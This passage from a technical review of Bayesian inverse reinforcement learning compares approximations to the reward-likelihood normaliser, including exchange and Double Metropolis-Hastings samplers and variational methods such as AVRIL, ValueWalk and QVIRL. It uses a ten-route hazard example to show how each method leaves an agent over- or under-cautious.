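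After one demonstration, the agent's belief slightly overstates the hazard on average. Even so, at s = 2.4 the agent wrongly crosses half the time, because its belief is below the threshold in half of the cases. At s = 3 it wrongly detours one time in eight. An average belief close to the exact one doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a planner acts on the belief it has in each case.

These shares are sensitive to the stakes. With one hazardous draw, the agent detours whenever s is below 2.39, so it only just crosses at 2.4. It would wrongly cross one time in eight at s = 2.3 and wrongly detour half the time at s = 2.9.

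After five demonstrations, the average belief is too low instead of too high, even though the agent still draws three routes and forms its estimate in the same way. The exact probability is now 0.97, so drawing hazardous routes can raise the belief by at most 0.03, while drawing three safe routes leaves it at 0.50, which is 0.47 too low. The planner then crosses at both s = 2.4 and s = 3, where it should detour, but it gets both decisions right with any other draw. So, at least for these two decisions, the same approximation can make the agent over-cautious when it has little evidence, but causes only under-caution when it has more.

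In the cup example, Hoegerman and Losey find that the belief error shrinks towards zero as the number of draws, N, rises from 2 to 400. But even with 100 draws in the ten-route example, the estimate for "averse" is typically off by about 10%, and such errors compound with each demonstration. The relative error in the estimate falls in proportion to 1/√N, while its effect on the odds grows roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, K. Keeping the effect constant with five times as many demonstrations therefore takes about 25 times as many draws.

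The ten routes are also unusually easy to sample, because half of them are good under either hypothesis. Most random motions of a robot arm are useless, so a small sample of them will often include no good ones, as in the table row with three hazardous draws.

Recent methods sample more selectively. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses importance sampling, which draws trajectories from a policy that the agent is also learning and divides each trajectory's term by the probability of drawing that trajectory. If the policy produces good trajectories more often, fewer draws are wasted, and the division corrects for their higher frequency.

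*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) starts from a sum over the demonstration and a finite set of other observed trajectories. Adding the demonstrated route to the three random ones keeps the ten-route agent's belief from becoming so extreme, because the estimated likelihood can no longer exceed one. With three hazardous draws, the probability of "averse" is 0.79 instead of 0.98. But the average probability drops to 0.62, so the typical error now lowers the agent's belief in "averse". Every decision at s = 2.4 and s = 3 stays the same as in the table, so the less extreme belief doesn't improve behaviour in these two cases.

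### Using only the best trajectory

Maximising avoids the randomness of sampling. The agent looks for the best trajectory under w and uses that one term as the normaliser. Li and colleagues justify this by Laplace's method, a standard way of approximating an integral from the integrand's highest point. The search can be demanding because, for each candidate reward, their robot has to find the best sequence of pushes a person could have made, including when to push and how hard. They therefore run the search in advance for a set of sampled weights and store the answers. If a search stops short of the best sequence, the normaliser is too small and the candidate reward looks more probable than it should.

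Hoegerman and Losey's third proposition is that the error from maximising vanishes as β grows. They compare the best trajectory with a finite number of others, all strictly worse. Each exponential in the sum grows or shrinks with β at a rate set by its trajectory's reward, so at high enough β the best trajectory's term is nearly the whole sum.

The ten-route example breaks the assumption of a single best trajectory. Under "indifferent" all ten routes are equally good, and under "averse" the five safe ones are. The maximum is 1 in both cases when the programmer counts hazards, so the agent that maximises keeps the probability of "averse" at 0.50 however large β is. The exact probability rises to 0.67, because an indifferent person picks any given safe route one time in ten and an averse person picks it one time in five. After five demonstrations of safe routes, the agent that maximises is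 still at 0.50, while the exact probability is 0.97.

The bias has a clear direction, which comes from the same algebra as before:

P_max(w | D) ∝ P(w | D) · [Z(w) / largest term]ᴷ

The ratio in brackets is roughly the number of alternatives about as good as the best. In the ten-route example it is 10 for "indifferent" and 5.09 for "averse". Maximising therefore favours rewards under which many choices would have been fine. When the agent is unsure whether the person minds a hazard, this makes the agent not cautious enough.

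Exact ties may be rare in real tasks, but the maximum can also be inaccurate when one route is only slightly better than the rest. Suppose the route the person takes is slightly shorter than the others and worth 0.1 more under both hypotheses. The third proposition then applies, and the maximum does become exact as β grows. But the exact probability of "averse" is still 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.64 at β = 10, and it falls to 0.51 only at about β = 50, because the approximation is accurate only when β multiplied by the gap between the best route and the next best is large. The maximum gives 0.50 at every β. The exact probability approaches that value because a near-perfect planner would take the shortest route whether or not it minded hazards. Setting β to 50 just to make the maximum accurate would therefore replace an approximation error with a model error.

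When the choices form a continuum, the single best trajectory isn't quite enough to approximate the normaliser either. In the cup example, each reward has one best angle, but the angles next to it are almost as good. The "horizontal" reward falls off five times as steeply as the "vertical" one, so it has about a fifth as many near-best angles. Raising β narrows both ranges in the same proportion, so at high β maximising understates the odds of "horizontal" by a factor of five, however large β becomes.

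The belief error still goes to zero for almost every demonstration, as Hoegerman and Losey report, because at high β most angles are such strong evidence that a factor of five hardly matters. Averaged over all angles, the error is about 3 percentage points at β = 5. However, it always reaches about 38 points at some ambiguous angle near π/12 (15 degrees), although the range of angles with large errors narrows as β rises. An agent could therefore use the maximum safely if it mostly sees clear demonstrations, but not if it has to learn from borderline choices.

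Laplace's method in full addresses this with a second factor that measures how sharply the reward curves around the demonstration. Levine and Koltun (2012), whom Hoegerman and Losey also cite for the maximum, keep this factor in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. A sharp peak means that few alternatives are nearly as good, which makes the demonstration more likely under such a reward. Li and colleagues' version drops the factor. Levine and Koltun's calculation, however, considers only small changes to the demonstrated path. They give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is not the best. Their method can learn from the turns, but gets no information from the routes the driver passed over.

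In their fourth proposition, Hoegerman and Losey argue that as β grows, maximising is at least as accurate as averaging, because a finite sample can miss the best trajectory. In the cup example with ten draws, averaging is more accurate at low β and maximising at high β, and they note that the crossover depends on the problem. With ties, there may be no crossover. In the ten-route example with one demonstration, maximising is 0.17 too low as β goes to infinity, while averaging over just three draws is off by 0.12 on average.

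## Samplers that cancel the normaliser, and the errors they keep

Ignoring, averaging and maximising all replace Z(w) with another number. Statisticians had the same problem with models of magnets and social networks, and found a way to avoid computing Z(w). Their sampler simulates a choice each time it proposes new weights, which makes Z(w) cancel. If the simulator is perfect, the sampler gives the exact posterior. Hoegerman and Losey adapted the sampler for robots, using an imperfect simulator. Their version typically errs by learning too little from the person.

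### Simulating a choice

To decide whether to move from w to w′, a Metropolis-Hastings sampler needs the ratio Z(w)/Z(w′). In the method of Møller and colleagues, which Murray and colleagues review, the sampler's state includes a simulated trajectory x as well as the weights. Each proposal of w′ comes with a new trajectory, simulated from a person with weights w′. The probability of simulating that trajectory has Z(w′) in its denominator. The acceptance rule divides by this probability, so its Z(w′) cancels the one in the likelihood. The old trajectory cancels Z(w) in the same way.

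However, the designer has to choose a distribution for the stored trajectory, usually by guessing a fixed set of weights, and a poor guess makes the sampler get stuck. Suppose the guess in the ten-route example is "indifferent". If the sampler is at "averse" and its stored route is hazardous, it accepts a safe replacement only 2% of the time, even when the proposal leaves the weights unchanged.

Murray and colleagues' exchange algorithm needs no guess. With one demonstration ξ, and proposals that are as likely in one direction as in the other, each step goes as follows:

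1. From the current weights w, propose w′.
2. Simulate a choice x by a person with weights w′.
3. Compute a = [P(w′) / P(w)] · exp(β (w′ − w)·(φ(ξ) − φ(x))).
4. Move to w′ with probability a, or with certainty if a is above one.

Neither Z(w) nor Z(w′) appears. The agent only compares the features of what the person did with those of what the simulated person did. Because it uses the difference between them, a feature's zero point doesn't matter. The major weakness of ignoring Z was that the zero point did matter.

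In the ten-route example, after one safe demonstration, the sampler always accepts a move from "indifferent" to "averse", because a is never below one. For the reverse move, it simulates an indifferent person, who takes a safe route half the time and a hazardous one the other half. If the simulated route is safe, a is 1, and if it is hazardous, a is 0.018. The average chance of moving is 0.509, so in the long run the sampler spends 1/1.509 of its steps at "averse", which matches the exact answer of 0.66. The sampler never computes either normaliser, but 0.509 is also their ratio, 5.09/10.

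This is no accident. Averaged over simulated choices, exp(β (w − w′)·φ(x)) equals Z(w)/Z(w′), so each simulation provides a noisy but unbiased estimate of the missing ratio. An unbiased estimate isn't enough by itself, because the sampler caps the acceptance probability at one, and capping a noisy number changes its average. The algorithm is exact for a different reason. Write

A = P(w) · exp(β w·φ(ξ)) · exp(β w′·φ(x))

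and let B be the same expression with w and w′ swapped. The chance that the sampler is at w, simulates x and moves to w′ is proportional to the smaller of A and B, divided by Z(w)·Z(w′). Swapping w and w′ changes nothing in that quantity. For every x, therefore, the sampler goes from w to w′ as often as it comes back, and the posterior stays as it is.

Cornish and Wang (2026), in *A categorical account of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, analyse Metropolis-Hastings samplers in which repeating a proposed move undoes it, as with a swap. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for such a sampler to balance its moves. These conditions are useful because small changes to the algorithm can break the balance, as two examples below show.

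These samplers are exact, but the noise in the simulated choice can make them reject proposals that a sampler with the true Z would accept. Murray and colleagues found this effect modest when the proposed weights were close to the current ones. In a test with a bell-curve model, their algorithm quickly reached the acceptance rate of a sampler that knew the normaliser, while Møller and colleagues' method did much worse.

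The more serious problem is that step 2 needs an exact draw from P(x | w′), and running a Markov chain for a long time gives only an approximate one. Perfect samplers exist for some models, including the Ising model, but they become very slow as the model grows. Haran and colleagues could not use one in any of their three test problems. In reward inference, exact draws are easiest to get when Z(w) can be computed directly, which leaves little need for a sampler that cancels it. On a small map, for example, the backward calculation of Ziebart and colleagues allows exact simulation of routes but also gives Z(w).

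### A simulator that starts from the demonstration

In 2010 Liang proposed Double Metropolis-Hastings, which replaces the exact draw with a short Markov chain. The outer chain moves through the weights as before. At each outer step, an inner chain starts from some trajectory, proposes small changes to it, and accepts or rejects each one according to the reward under w′. After a set number of inner steps, the sampler uses the trajectory the inner chain has reached. The inner chain holds w′ fixed, so it never needs Z(w′).

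Hoegerman and Losey start the inner chain at one of the person's demonstrations, which is reasonable because a demonstration is already a typical choice for someone with the true weights. But the sampler then compares the simulated trajectory with that same demonstration. If the inner chain has not moved, φ(ξ) − φ(x) is zero and the acceptance ratio depends only on the prior. If the chain never moves, the agent's posterior is therefore the same as its prior.

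With a few inner steps, the result lies between the prior and the exact posterior. Suppose that, in the ten-route example, each inner step proposes a switch between safe and hazardous routes with probability one in ten, and otherwise proposes a route of the same kind. With five demonstrations, the sampler runs a separate inner chain from each.

| Inner steps | "Averse" after 1 safe demonstration | At s = 2.4 | "Averse" after 5 | At s = 3 |
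|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | crosses | 0.50 | crosses |
| 2 | 0.55 | crosses | 0.73 | crosses |
| 4 | 0.58 | crosses | 0.85 | detours |
| 10 | 0.64 | detours | 0.95 | detours |
| 20 | 0.66 | detours | 0.97 | detours |
| Exact | 0.66 | detours | 0.97 | detours |

The agent with too few inner steps is under-cautious here because it has only partly updated on behaviour that was a reason for caution. If the person had driven across a hazard, the exact probability of "averse" would be 0.03. An agent whose inner chain never moved would still be at 0.50, and it would make detours that the person has shown to be unnecessary. The error keeps the agent close to its prior, usually with too wide a posterior, so it can make the agent either bolder or more timid, depending on what the person did.

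If the inner chain always began at the same hazardous route and never moved, the probability of "averse" after one safe demonstration would be 0.98. Starting the chain at the demonstration avoids this kind of false confidence.

The widening is also likely to be uneven when there are several features. Small changes to a robot arm's path quickly alter its length or average height, so the agent learns those weights well. Such changes rarely take the arm round the other side of a vase, so the simulated trajectory keeps the demonstration's value on that feature and the weight stays near its prior. Levine and Koltun's local calculation has a similar gap, since it uses no information from the routes a driver chose not to take. A designer who relies on the demonstrations to teach caution about the vase could find that the agent has learned the other weights but not that one.

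### Telling whether the inner chain is long enough

Running the sampler for longer doesn't reveal the error, because the outer chain can converge to the wrong distribution. Haran and colleagues note that Double Metropolis-Hastings has no theoretical guarantees unless the inner and outer chains grow long together, which is impractical, and that the usual convergence checks don't apply.

They recommend a diagnostic published by Kang and colleagues in 2024. For samples from the exact posterior, the average squared slope of the log posterior and its average curvature add up to zero. The diagnostic measures how far the sum is from zero, allowing for random variation. Haran and colleagues tried it on a Potts model, a grid of 30 by 30 cells in four colours. The samples scored worst with 80 inner updates per step, and the diagnostic supported using 100 or more. The right number will differ between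 problems, so a designer can't apply this one to robots, but the result suggests that a "short" inner run can mean a hundred updates.

The published diagnostic squares the sum, so it shows the size of an error but not its direction. If the posterior is a bell curve, the unsquared sum is positive when the samples are too spread out and negative when they are too tightly bunched. For a reward posterior, the slope depends on the gap between the demonstrated features and their average under w, which the agent can estimate from simulated trajectories. The simulations for this check would have to be much longer than the ones being tested, or they would have the same fault.

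### One simulated trajectory for K demonstrations

With K separate demonstrations, the likelihood contains Z(w)ᴷ, and the exchange algorithm needs K simulated choices to cancel it. Murray and colleagues use N exact draws for N observations in their bell-curve test. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2025), in *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models*, state the same requirement and call it a bottleneck. The exponent in the acceptance ratio should therefore contain

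φ(ξ₁) + … + φ(ξ_K) − φ(x₁) − … − φ(x_K)

Hoegerman and Losey's algorithm, as printed, simulates only one trajectory x and uses it K times:

φ(ξ₁) + … + φ(ξ_K) − K·φ(x)

The normalisers still cancel in the formula, since each appears to the same power in the numerator and denominator. But moves in the two directions no longer balance, because the sampler drew x only once. The probability of that draw contributes one factor of Z(w′), while the formula treats x as K independent draws.

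In the ten-route example, suppose the sampler is at "averse" after five safe demonstrations and considers moving to "indifferent". If it simulates five routes, it moves only if nearly all of them are safe, and the chance of moving is 0.509⁵, or 0.034. This gives the exact probability of "averse", 0.97. If it simulates one route and uses it five times, it moves whenever that route is safe, which happens half the time, and the probability of "averse" falls to 0.67.

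Additional safe demonstrations won't raise the probability of "averse". The sampler treats the person's five ordinary choices as one very careful choice, which is the reverse of what MaxEnt-Z did to the designer's single choice. An expected-value planner with this posterior is under-cautious, because it crosses at s = 3 however often the person has avoided the hazard. The sampler also underweights evidence against "averse". After five hazardous routes, the exact probability of "averse" is below one in ten million, but the shared trajectory leaves it at about 0.02.

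This error adds to any error from a short inner chain, because the figures above assume a perfect simulator. It is easy to fix by running the inner chain K times. Hoegerman and Losey's code may well differ from the printed pseudocode and draw a separate trajectory for each demonstration.

The problem does not arise in their other version of the method, which they designed for corrections. Someone who corrects a robot several times in a row often reacts to what went wrong the last time, so Hoegerman and Losey model the whole sequence as one choice among possible sequences. The reward of a sequence includes a penalty for large jumps between successive corrections. This model has a single normaliser, so it is correct to simulate just one sequence.

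### Simulated people and real ones

Hoegerman and Losey compared Double Metropolis-Hastings with ignoring, averaging and maximising in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee. Each task had two features, such as how far the box moved and how far the arm travelled. For each task they created 100 simulated people with random weights, and each person gave three demonstrations. They ran every task at β = 5 and β = 25. In preliminary runs, simulated people acted almost at random when β was below 5 and always chose the best trajectory when it was above 25.

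They measured the distance between the person's true weights and the mean of the robot's posterior. In every task and at both values of β, ignoring Z gave the largest error and Double Metropolis-Hastings gave the smallest. In the box-pushing task at β = 5, its advantage over each of the other three methods was statistically significant. On the cup example, Double Metropolis-Hastings took 20% longer than averaging or maximising to run the same number of iterations, so the extra computing time seems acceptable, at least in small problems.

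This is evidence about the posterior because the simulated people had random weights and chose according to the same Boltzmann model that the robot assumed. If the robot's prior also matches the distribution the weights were drawn from, no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the mean of the exact posterior. The method with the smallest error therefore probably has the mean closest to the exact one.

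It is not evidence about the spread, however, because two posteriors with the same mean would get the same score even if one were three times as wide as the other. In the ten-route example with three demonstrations, a shared simulated trajectory would give 0.67 instead of the exact 0.88, so the posterior could have been too wide. Hoegerman and Losey could have tested this with the same simulated people by counting how often the true weights fell inside the region the robot gave 90% probability. With an exact posterior, that should happen for about 90 people in every 100.

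The user study had ten participants, eight of whom had worked with robots before. The researchers showed each participant the motion the robot ought to learn, and the participant then pushed the arm to correct its starting motion. Each of the three tasks had three or four features and three target rewards. Treating the corrections as a connected sequence reduced the methods' error overall. With the corrections treated this way, Double Metropolis-Hastings had lower error than each alternative. It also had lower regret when the robot followed the best trajectory for its estimated weights.

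Real people do not follow the Boltzmann model exactly, so the result suggests that the advantage survives some model error. But the study had only ten participants, and they were copying a goal they had just seen rather than expressing their own. Regret also measures only the plan based on the mean weights, and a cautious robot that planned for the worst case with the same posterior might have behaved quite differently. Neither the simulations nor the user study introduced a feature that was absent from training.

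### Averaging several simulated choices

*Noisy Monte Carlo* (Alquier, Friel and colleagues, 2014) studies samplers that average several simulated choices for each demonstration to get a less noisy estimate of Z(w)/Z(w′), along with similar approximations. With any finite number of draws above one, such a sampler is generally inexact. It is exact with one draw, because that is the exchange algorithm, and in the limit of infinitely many, because the average is then the true ratio.

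The cap on the acceptance probability causes this. Averaging makes the estimated ratio less noisy, so the sampler accepts more moves, but acceptance can rise more in one direction than in the other. In the ten-route example with one safe demonstration, if the prior odds are changed to 2 to 1 against "averse", the exact probability of "averse" is 0.50. The sampler returns 0.50 with one simulated route, 0.41 with two, 0.40 with five and 0.47 with a hundred. At s = 1.8, an expected-value planner should detour, but it crosses if it uses the estimate from two simulated routes.

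The error can also run in the opposite direction. If the prior odds favour "averse" by 2 to 1 and the person takes a hazardous route, the exact probability of "averse" is 0.067, while two simulated routes give 0.075. A designer who goes from one draw to two to improve accuracy can therefore make the posterior less accurate, and can't easily predict the direction of the error.

Alquier and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero at least as fast as a constant divided by √N, where N is now the number of simulated choices per step. The constant contains the fourth power of exp(TS), where T is the largest possible size of the weights and S the largest possible size of the features. For one hazard with a weight of up to 4, that factor is e¹⁶, or about 9 million, so the bound gives a designer no useful limit on the error until N reaches tens of trillions.

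Their experiments were more encouraging. They generated 20 Ising grids of 16 by 16 cells, small enough that the normaliser could be computed exactly in about 37 minutes per grid, and gave every sampler 30 seconds per grid. The noisy exchange algorithm with 100 extra draws came much closer to the true posterior means than the ordinary exchange algorithm, which rejects more proposals and so explored less of the posterior in that time. For a robot that has to act soon, a sampler with a small permanent bias may likewise be better than one that is exact only in the long run.

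### Unbiased estimates with the wrong sign

Another approach keeps the long-run guarantee without needing an exact simulator. The sampler replaces the true likelihood with an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average. It still converges to the exact posterior, provided it keeps each accepted estimate instead of drawing a new one.

The obstacle is that Z(w) sits in the denominator. Averaging random trajectories gives an unbiased estimate of Z(w), but dividing one by that estimate does not give an unbiased estimate of 1/Z(w). Lyne, Girolami and colleagues (2015), in *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods*, get round this with an infinite series. For "averse" in the ten-route example, where Z is 5.09, a first guess of 10 gives

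1/5.09 = (1/10) · (1 + 0.491 + 0.491² + …)

Here 0.491 is 1 − 5.09/10. The agent can estimate each power without bias by multiplying independent estimates of Z. It stops at a random term and scales up the later terms to compensate for the runs that stop before reaching them. This is the Russian roulette of the title. With K demonstrations, the agent needs an unbiased estimate of 1/Z(w)ᴷ, which is harder still.

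If some estimate of Z is well above the first guess, a factor in the series becomes negative, and the estimated likelihood may too. Lyne and colleagues run the sampler on the absolute value, record the sign of each accepted estimate, and use the signs as weights when they average over the samples. That works for expected-value planning, which needs only an average. It isn't clear what a worst-case planner should do with a sample whose weight is minus one. The agent can't just discard such samples, because they cancel some of the positive ones. Haran and colleagues also point out that the method takes a lot of computation, because every step needs several separate estimates of Z.

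### Recent methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to avoid simulating from the full model. Chen and colleagues start from a simplified model whose normaliser is easy to compute, such as the Ising model with the interactions between particles switched off. They draw samples from the simplified model and reweight them to estimate how its normaliser differs from the real one. This yields an exact sampler, which uses a series similar to the roulette method, and a faster approximate one. The number of draws also no longer depends on the number of observations.

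The closest equivalent in reward learning would be a person with β = 0, who chooses at random and whose normaliser is the number of options. But reweighting random trajectories is the same as the averaging shortcut, so it would have the same trouble with robot arms. The method could still help if a designer found a better simplified model, such as a person who attends to only a few features.

Hofstadler and Rudolf (2026), in *Error bounds for simultaneous Wasserstein contractive adaptive increasingly rare MCMC*, analyse a sampler that keeps adding draws to its estimate of Z as it runs, updating the estimate after 1, 3, 6, 10 steps and so on. This amounts to averaging with an N that never stops increasing, so the bias fades. In the best case they analyse, halving the mean squared error takes a little over four times as much computation, compared with about twice as much for an ordinary sampler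 that can evaluate Z quickly. Their error bound covers averages over the posterior, such as the expected reward of a plan, but not the lowest reward in a handful of samples.

For models with only a few unknown weights, interpolation may be quicker than any of these. Haran and colleagues tested a method that estimates the normaliser at a few settings and fits a smooth curve between them. On the Potts model, which has one unknown parameter, 20 settings were enough to pass the diagnostic, and the run took 2.4 minutes, the shortest of those that passed. The number of settings needed would rise quickly with the number of weights.

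Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2025), in *Conjugate Generalized Bayesian Inference for Discrete Doubly Intractable Problems*, replace the posterior with a generalised one that needs no intractable normaliser and, for some discrete models, has a closed form. They prove that it behaves well as the amount of data grows, but that guarantee offers little assurance when there are only three demonstrations. Even with unlimited computation, an agent that used the generalised posterior would differ from one that used the exact posterior.

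### What it would take for inverse reward design

The exchange algorithm would also work in principle when the evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote. The sampler would simulate a designer whose true weights are w′ and compare the training behaviour of the simulated proxy with that of the real one. It would simulate the designer by running an inner chain over possible proxies, starting from the one the real designer wrote.

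Each inner step would require solving a planning problem, so running 100 inner steps for each of 10,000 outer steps would require solving a million, far more than Sample-Z would need. The agent could save effort by restricting the simulated designer to a list of proxies it has already solved, but then it could calculate the normaliser by adding up the exponentials over the list and would not need to cancel it.

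A short inner chain would cause the same problem here as elsewhere. The simulated proxy would produce nearly the same training behaviour as the real one, so the agent would learn little from the designer's choice. In Lavaland with terrain indicators, this would not affect the inferred lava weight, because training gives no information about it anyway. But the agent would stay unsure about grass and dirt, and a worst-case planner might start to avoid ground that the designer had already shown to be fine.

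## Variational posteriors: speed against overconfidence

A sampler builds up a posterior one step at a time, and in reward inference each step can require solving a new planning problem. Variational inference replaces sampling with a single optimisation. The designer picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and the agent searches the family for the member closest to the posterior. This often takes minutes where a sampler takes hours. But the closest member may be too narrow, and the agent then acts confidently on rewards that the evidence leaves uncertain.

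How overconfident a variational posterior is depends on the method. In one test on 100 small maps, 90% intervals contained the true reward 52% of the time with an older variational method and 90% of the time with a newer one. Even with the newer method, the planner's caution had large drawbacks and little benefit.

### Where the computing time goes

The variational methods discussed here use the action form of the likelihood, so the normaliser is only a short sum over actions. Most of the computation goes into the Q-values in that sum, because finding them for a new candidate reward means working out how to behave optimally under it.

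Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that with neural networks this step can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times. Even on small gridworlds, a sampler took about 155 seconds, while the variational reward model in *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trained in about 4.5 seconds and led to policies that did as well or better.

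The fast alternative to sampling used to be a single best guess at the reward, which gives an agent no information about its uncertainty. An approximate posterior can at least indicate the regions where the agent has seen no demonstrations. This is a good argument for variational inference as long as the posterior's spread is roughly right. If the spread is much too narrow, a cautious planner will act almost as if it had only a single guess.

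### The evidence lower bound

Let q be the distribution the agent is fitting. The usual measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The agent can't compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because that requires the posterior's own constant, P(D). Instead it maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

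ELBO(q) = (average of log P(D | w) under q) − KL(q ‖ P(w))

The first term of the ELBO favours weights that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. The ELBO also equals log P(D) minus the divergence from q to the posterior. Since P(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior.

In the ten-route example, q is a single number, the probability of "averse". After one safe demonstration, setting q to 1 gives a first term of −1.63 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of −2.32. Leaving q at 0.5 gives a total of −1.97, with no penalty. The total is highest, at −1.91, when q is 0.66, the exact posterior.

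The ELBO removes P(D) but not Z(w), which remains in log P(D | w). A designer who ignores Z(w) here will get the same wrong beliefs as one who ignores it in a sampler.

The optimisation finds the exact posterior only if the family contains it. Otherwise, the fitted distribution q tends to be too narrow, because the optimisation minimises the KL divergence from q to the posterior. In this direction, the divergence penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing regions where the posterior has probability.

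*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that when the unknowns are correlated, a factorised fit, which treats them as independent, can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the individual variances, the individual precisions, or the generalised variance, which measures overall spread. When the fit and the true posterior are both Gaussian, minimising the KL divergence in the usual direction matches the precisions. Each unknown then gets the variance it would have if all the others were known, which is too small for any unknown that is correlated with the rest.

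An approximation can score well overall and still be overconfident. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, show that as the number of unknowns grows, the entropy gap per unknown between the approximate and true posteriors can almost vanish while every variance is still too small by the same factor.

### AVRIL's single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. The reward encoder takes a state (or a state and an action) and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. The second network outputs a single Q-value for each action. AVRIL is fast because it never solves a planning problem for a sampled reward.

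Something has to tie the two networks together. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the Q-value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. The Q-network therefore implies a reward at each demonstrated step, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), and AVRIL asks the encoder to find this implied reward likely. The strength of this soft constraint is λ. For each step, the agent maximises

log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

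The reward distribution q(R) doesn't appear in the first term, so the demonstrations act only on the Q-network. The encoder receives only one implied reward per step and never compares different rewards by how well they explain the person's choices.

The exact posterior includes many Q-functions, because different Q-functions can produce the same choices. Q-values of 3 and 1 for a person's two options give the same choice probabilities as Q-values of 13 and 11. If both options end the task, the Q-values are the rewards themselves, so the second pair implies rewards that are 10 higher. A posterior that includes both possibilities will have a wide spread of rewards, but a single Q-function gives only one of them. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call learning one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards "theoretically suspect", and aim instead for a policy that reflects the expected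 reward.

The spread that remains comes mostly from λ. Suppose the implied reward at a step equals the prior mean. Maximising the last two terms then gives

fitted variance = (1 − λ) × prior variance

The encoder returns the prior when λ is near zero, and the variance collapses to zero when λ is 1 or above. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula because repeating a step adds equally to both terms, so an agent that has seen a choice a hundred times is no surer of the reward than one that has seen it once.

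If the implied reward is far from the prior mean, the approximation can overstate the agent's uncertainty instead of understating it. When λ is 0.5 and the implied reward is two prior standard deviations above the prior mean, the best fit's mean is only 0.56 standard deviations above it. The best fit's variance is 1.3 times the prior's, so the agent is less certain than it was before the demonstrations.

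On a map of nine squares, Bajgar and colleagues found that the spread was sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five squares where a sampler estimated it at between 40 and 64, and at λ = 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight squares. The collapse began at a smaller λ than the formula predicts. This may be because rewards on this map depended only on the square, while each square had five actions. If the constraint counts all five actions but the KL term counts each square once, λ is effectively five times larger, and the collapse should begin at 0.2.

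Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *KD-BIRL* that AVRIL can also be underconfident, although overconfidence is the more common finding. On a map of four squares, AVRIL's posterior for one square's reward was almost uniform even though the true reward was zero, while samples from Ramachandran and Amir's original method lay close to the true value.

AVRIL's original experiments were unlikely to expose either problem. In the main experiment, AVRIL used hospital records to learn when doctors put intensive-care patients on a ventilator, and it matched held-out decisions more accurately than the competing methods. This tests the Q-network but provides little evidence about the reward posterior. Chan and van der Schaar also plotted the reward's standard deviation on a gridworld and found it high wherever the expert had not been. But the colours were scaled, so the plot shows that the uncertainty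 was in the right places but not whether it was large enough.

MAVRL, by Baur and colleagues, extends AVRIL to comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, and keeps the single Q-function and the constraint. They report stable performance over a wide range of λ, but they measured the returns of policies trained on the learned reward, which could stay the same even if the variance changed a great deal. In their tests, demonstrations noisier than the model assumed cut performance to between 38% and 50% of its normal level, even when the agent had all four kinds of feedback. Corrupting any one of the other kinds left performance at 90% or more of normal.

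### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) is a sampler that avoids repeated planning without relying on a single Q-function. Computing Q-values from a reward takes a lot of computation, but recovering the reward from Q-values takes only one application of the equation above. ValueWalk therefore proposes a full set of Q-values, computes the reward they imply, and uses the Q-values to evaluate the likelihood and the reward to evaluate the prior. A correction factor accounts for sampling Q-values when the prior is defined over rewards. The calculation is also smooth enough for the sampler to use the posterior's gradient, so it can make large moves that are still likely to be accepted.

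On a map of nine squares, ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds per effective sample, compared with 0.86 for Ramachandran and Amir's sampler. On a map of 144 squares, the times were 0.77 and 246 seconds. The two samplers produced matching posteriors on the smallest map, so ValueWalk's speed did not seem to reduce its accuracy.

The samples also have features that a simple family of independent bell curves can't represent. The person headed for a goal square, which could mean that the goal was good or that everywhere else was bad. The goal's reward could therefore be negative only if other squares were negative too. The posterior for a hazardous square had a long tail on one side, and some pairs of rewards had sharp boundaries between possible and impossible combinations. On the same map, AVRIL's posterior assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the hazard and the goal.

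Sampling Q-values is still slow outside gridworlds. On standard control problems, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours and AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

### QVIRL and its approximations

QVIRL, from August 2026, combines ValueWalk's idea with a variational fit. Bajgar and colleagues give the Q-values a joint Gaussian distribution and derive the reward posterior from it. A neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each Q-value, and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Q-values with similar embeddings are highly correlated, so the agent can be sure of the difference between two actions' Q-values while unsure of the Q-values themselves, a kind of uncertainty that AVRIL loses.

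Keeping everything Gaussian takes several approximations. The reward is a Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, and the next state's value is the highest Q-value among its actions. The maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the quantities two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian that has about the same mean and variance.

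Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler approximation, which replaces the distribution of the maximum Q-value with that of the action with the highest mean. This makes the agent too optimistic about the reward when it is unsure what to do next. If two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum averages 0.56, but the approximation uses 0. This undervalues the next state, so the agent has to infer a higher current reward to explain the same Q-value. On a nine-square map, the error showed up in two squares. The main results use Clark's method.

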